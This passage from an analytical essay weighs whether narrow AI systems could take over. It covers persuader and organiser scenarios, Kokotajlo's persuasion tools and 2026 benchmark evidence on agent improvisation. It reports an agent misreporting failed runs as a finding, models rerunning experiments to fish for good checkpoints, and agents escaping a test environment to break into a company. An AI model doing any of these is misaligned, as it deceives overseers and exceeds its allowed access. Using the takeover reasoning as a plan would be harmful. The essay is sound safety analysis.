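An organiser like this could greatly improve the system's chances. In the earlier example with twenty obstacles, half of them unfamiliar, the system had about one chance in 1,700 of getting past them all. If the organiser gets past each unfamiliar obstacle 90 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about one in five. Even with a 50 per cent chance that she quits or seizes control for herself, it is still about one in ten. Her loyalty has to hold, but the system doesn't need to find the right helper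 again at every obstacle. An organiser like this seems to be the best candidate for a counterexample to the fourth premise.

This arrangement requires a lot of the persuader. To correct the organiser, the persuader has to notice that she has drifted from its goal, even though her reports will be about banks and court cases that it doesn't understand. It can easily check whether ministers are signing its drafts, but if it wanted something less visible, such as control of a country's electricity supply, it would have to rely on her reports. It would also have to be more convincing than her family, her rivals and every other AI system she consulted. If she fell ill or went to prison, it would need to recognise a suitable replacement.

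A system that could do all this would have to understand ambition, loyalty and deceit very well, though it might know almost nothing about electricity or law. Whether it counts as narrow depends partly on where the boundary is drawn, as discussed in the previous section, but it would be much narrower than the systems in Karnofsky's story.

Few other specialised skills would work in the same way. A trading system can pay people for their labour and some of their judgement, but an employee who discovers that the system can't tell good work from bad has a strong incentive to cheat. If a narrow system does take over through accomplices, it will almost certainly be one that specialises in dealing with people.

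### When nobody steers

People may follow a narrow AI system's output because it makes them money, because they are used to it or because they believe in it. While they do, they will also deal with obstacles that threaten the system. This can happen even when neither the system nor any person is directing the process.

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that software for influencing people's beliefs doesn't need general intelligence and could become powerful before anyone builds a generally intelligent system. His examples included software that analyses audiences, selects what people read, talks to them, or coaches someone through a difficult conversation. He expected ideological movements to use these tools to keep their members and win new ones, which would probably leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies. He thought the tools would probably improve slowly and defences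 would improve too, leaving society somewhat worse at reasoning together.

In the essay's subtitle, Kokotajlo asked whether this could be "AI takeover without AGI or agency". A reader objected that the essay was really about people gaining power over other people, or about a condition that makes other disasters more likely. Kokotajlo replied that this part of the title had been a mistake and that he couldn't remember why he had written it. The same reader, much like Clarke and Martin, hadn't really seen anyone make a case for takeover by a narrow AI system with goals, and could see no case for takeover by a system without goals.

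Kokotajlo offered a partial defence of his title. In his example, some people program a tool to persuade its users to maximise the number of paperclips, and try it on themselves as a joke. It works. They now want paperclips above all else, so they keep using the tool to make sure they never stop wanting them, and they set out to conquer the world. Humans do all the planning, fighting and research. He thought this could still count as an AI takeover, because an AI system would be making people reshape the world according to inhuman values.

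He called the paperclip version very unrealistic. Another commenter pointed out that anyone promoting paperclips would lose out to people promoting more attractive ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed. He was more worried that people would use such tools to strengthen their existing beliefs. A movement like that might do terrible things, but its goals would have come from people.

Profit or habit can lead people to protect a narrow AI system from obstacles. Suppose a company runs a program that chooses what millions of people read, and the program is good at nothing except keeping them reading. As in gradual disempowerment, the company clears obstacles for the program because doing so is profitable. The program doesn't need to be able to get past them itself. Habit can also protect a system, as with Sotala's corporate adviser, whose advice no employee dares to ignore.

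As worded, the fourth premise is false here, because people make up for everything the program lacks. But they get past obstacles in ways that serve their own interests. If obeying a new law costs less than fighting it, the company will obey, even if the program loses most of its influence. If another program makes more money, the company will switch to it. Soares argued that a long task requires somebody to keep finding new ways to reach the same goal. If nobody holds to that goal, each workaround can change it, and after twenty workarounds the arrangement may serve a quite different one.

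The program also decides very little. What people read affects how they vote, but the program doesn't set budgets or command armies.

Kokotajlo's paperclip story avoids the problem of changing targets because its characters deliberately use the tool to keep their goal fixed and do all the improvising themselves. Real movements could divide the work the same way, with a more ordinary goal than paperclips. Their members would have chosen the goal at the start, so it would be natural to call the result a human takeover. That description would be less natural if the members later had doubts and the tool dispelled them each time.

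## How well broadly general AI agents improvise

The objection rests on the assumption that a general agent, unlike a narrow system, would get around an unforeseen obstacle, for example by calling an electrician or reading a statute, and carry on. The leading AI models of 2026 are broad enough to test this assumption. If they improvise badly too, breadth doesn't give a system the advantage that the objection depends on.

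### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that tests how well an agent handles unfamiliar situations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests devised by François Chollet, released it in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the setup in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it what the squares represent, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to try things and watch what changes.

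ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities this takes. The agent has to explore, build a model of the game that predicts the effects of its actions, work out the goal from very few rewards, and plan how to reach it, revising the plan as new information appears. The persuader would need much the same abilities after the storm.

ARC Prize (2026) scores an agent on each level by comparing the number of actions it took with the number needed by people who had never seen the game, then combines the results across all the games. An agent that takes 80 actions where the human baseline is 40 gets only part of the credit. A score of 100 per cent means the agent finished every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Humans can solve all the games. Some games are kept hidden so that no one can memorise them.

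When the test came out, the best verified score by a leading model on hidden games was 0.51 per cent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It did this by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, and it invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. By November, according to ARC Prize's table of results, GPT-6.2 had scored 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 98 per cent.

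This is strong evidence for the objection's view of general agents. The best of them can now enter a situation without knowing its rules or goal and learn both about as efficiently as a person.

### How much depends on memory

But the scores vary widely with the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second kind, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when the record gets long. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with some from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

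| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Fable 5.2 is the best current system with the standard harness, but it falls well short of the human baseline. The models that lose most with this harness may be the worst at choosing what to write down. This choice is hard in an unfamiliar game because a player doesn't yet know which details will matter. An AI attempting a takeover over several months would face the same difficulty. Luna, the AI shop manager, failed to retrieve even its own attendance policy.

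Changes to the harness had already helped weaker models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense long records. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

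Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema, which makes the model write the rules of the game as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13 to 95 per cent with no change to the model. The public games are easier to do well on because harness designers can study them, and Schema also replayed games with low scores and kept the better result. But the gain is so large that these advantages probably don't explain all of it.

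So in July a very capable general model had most of what it needed to learn these games, but did badly until engineers gave it a better procedure. The robot policies similarly became more adaptable when engineers attached a general adviser. By September, GPT-6 Astra was forming compact rules for the games itself, though it still did much better with the adapter. General agents may therefore need outside help to improvise, but the amount they need has been shrinking quickly.

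### When something breaks halfway

The games are easier than a takeover in some ways. They are turn-based, so nothing changes while the agent thinks, and the score counts actions rather than hours. In a takeover, a government drafting a ban would keep working while the AI planned its next move. Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorising particular levels, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar games. Chollet's warning about practice therefore still applies, and some of the rise in scores since March may reflect familiarity with this kind of test.

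A more important difference is that the games are unfamiliar from the start, which gives an agent every reason to look for rules it doesn't know. The persuader has had four or five successful months by the time the power fails, so it must first notice that its old picture of the situation is wrong. A more direct test would give an agent a familiar job, let it make some progress, then disable one of its tools or change its task. It would measure how long the agent took to notice, and whether it then found another way to do the job or kept repeating what used to work.

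Something similar happened by accident at Epoch AI, a research group that gives AI models some of its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up, raised the limit and run the experiment again. Astra instead reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

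This was the same model that learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, so it could very likely have worked out how to raise a limit. It failed earlier, because it didn't treat the blank answers as a sign that something had gone wrong. The far narrower weather model that forecast a devastating storm as moderate had a similar fault. This one incident shows that a general agent can miss an obstacle it could easily have removed, though not how often this happens.

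General models do better when the surrounding software makes failures visible, as ASPIRE's detailed record did for its robot programs. In a takeover, an AI would have such a record of what happened on the servers, but not of the mood in a parliament.

In July 2026, AI agents built on general models left a test environment and broke into an outside company. Agents like these can evidently get into situations that nobody prepared them for. The incident is weaker evidence that breadth helps, though, because a specialised system might also do well at software security.

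### Work without a clear right answer

Most of a takeover would resemble office work more than a video game. Hong and colleagues asked models to do Epoch employees' regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standard they expect of a person. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 included so much information in one chart that it was hard to read, even though the model could look at many examples of Epoch's style.

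In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

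In the earlier arithmetic, a second or third try greatly improved a system's chances, so a habit of relying on first attempts is a considerable disadvantage. An agent tries again only if it recognises that its first attempt failed, and an agent that overrates its own work will often miss the failure. Preferring its own output to a person's could also lead it to ignore a good adviser.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested what models do when the obvious ideas run out. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. For comparison, they used a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which human researchers trained an AI model to learn from its own previous mistakes.

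On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gains, but this fell to 15 per cent after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Sol seems to have made these gains by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. When they got stuck, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

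GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training, but this helped less than one might expect. Astra got the best result by rebuilding part of the method from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to build the method, then gave up after several experiments went badly. Abandoning a known route to the target when it turns out to be difficult is close to the failure Soares considered fatal to long projects.

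This is a very demanding test, since most people couldn't invent a new training method either. A takeover also may not require much invention. For example, an agent banned from contacting officials might hire a lobbyist, which isn't a new idea. Reusing old ideas could be enough for most obstacles, if the agent picks a suitable one and tries another when the first fails.

General models can also produce new ideas in some fields. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team thinks AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, which quickly exposes mistakes. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known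 ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was uneven across types of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

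These tasks are all parts of AI research, the field that OpenAI's agents presumably know best. If five obstacles in a row resembled the easiest type of task, an agent would get past them all about 31 per cent of the time. If they resembled the hardest, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A single figure for how well a general agent copes with surprises would hide this difference. Research tasks are not the same as obstacles to a takeover, however, and an agent that could try again would do better.

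### Broad systems that adapt badly

Breadth and adaptability are different properties, though they tend to go together because a system that knows about many things has more to draw on when something unexpected happens. Breadth is how much a system can already deal with, and adaptability is how well it copes with the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol was extremely broad in July. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, yet it scored very badly on simple puzzle games, which puzzled OpenAI.

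ARC Prize's results show the same pattern across many models. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that require no exploration, whereas ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to learn by acting.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
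| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

These general-purpose models all do well on the puzzles, but their scores on the games range from almost nothing to perfect. Inkling 2 Small and Sonnet 5.5 are nearly level on the puzzles and 70 points apart on the games. Some of the spread comes from the harness, since GPT-5.6's score predates the adapter results and the highest scores came from runs with the adapter. But the harness can't easily explain the whole spread, because the leading models also differ by more than 30 points when they all use the standard harness.

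The opposite also happens. Faisal mentions a model that somebody trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It scored 36 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a far broader model, scored 10 per cent in ARC Prize's own results. The comparison is rough because the two may have faced different puzzles. But a model that small can't know much about the world, and it still solved a good number of puzzles that were new to it. The small agent that worked out how to use the angels against the zombies is a similar case.

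This counts against the objection's second premise. If broad systems can adapt badly and a narrow one can adapt fairly well within its field, calling a system "general" doesn't tell us whether it will get past an unforeseen obstacle. A defender could say that a broad system that can't improvise isn't a general agent, but that would make the premise true by definition.

The premise is more defensible as the claim that breadth is necessary, but not sufficient, for improvising during a takeover. None of the evidence from 2026 refutes that claim. The tiny puzzle-solver was not dealing with banks or parliaments, and all the systems that can do anything useful about either are broad.

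### A threshold or a slope

Leading models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 in spring and close to the maximum in autumn. That jump can look like evidence of a threshold, a level of generality at which systems suddenly become able to improvise. If such a threshold existed, the objection would be strong. Systems below it could be ignored as takeover threats, and regulators would have a real threshold to look for.

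The jump may be partly an illusion, though, because steady progress in several abilities can look like a leap when a task requires all of them. Suppose that finishing a level requires exploring, modelling the game, identifying the goal and planning, and that an agent succeeds at each half the time. If these are independent, it succeeds at all four about 6 per cent of the time. If its success rate on each rises steadily to 90 per cent, its overall success rate rises to 66 per cent. The intermediate scores of Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5.5 also fit a steep slope better than a sharp step. OpenAI's success rate on its own research tasks only doubled between March and October, which doesn't look like a threshold.

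Even a real threshold would offer limited reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher on the scale after engineers changed the software around it, so a system that tested below the threshold could quickly rise above it after a similar change. Aguirre's lighter rules for narrow systems would also have to allow for that.

If adaptability increases gradually with generality, even a very narrow system might take over, so the claim that only a general agent could do so is too strong. The objection still has force, though, because small differences in adaptability compound. Suppose a broad agent gets past each obstacle 95 per cent of the time and a narrower one 85 per cent. Over three obstacles, their chances of success are 86 and 61 per cent, a difference too small to rely on. Over twenty, they are 36 and 4 per cent, so the broad agent is about nine times as likely to succeed. Narrowness would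 therefore protect people fairly well against a system that had to get past many obstacles to take over, but much less well against one that had found a way with few.
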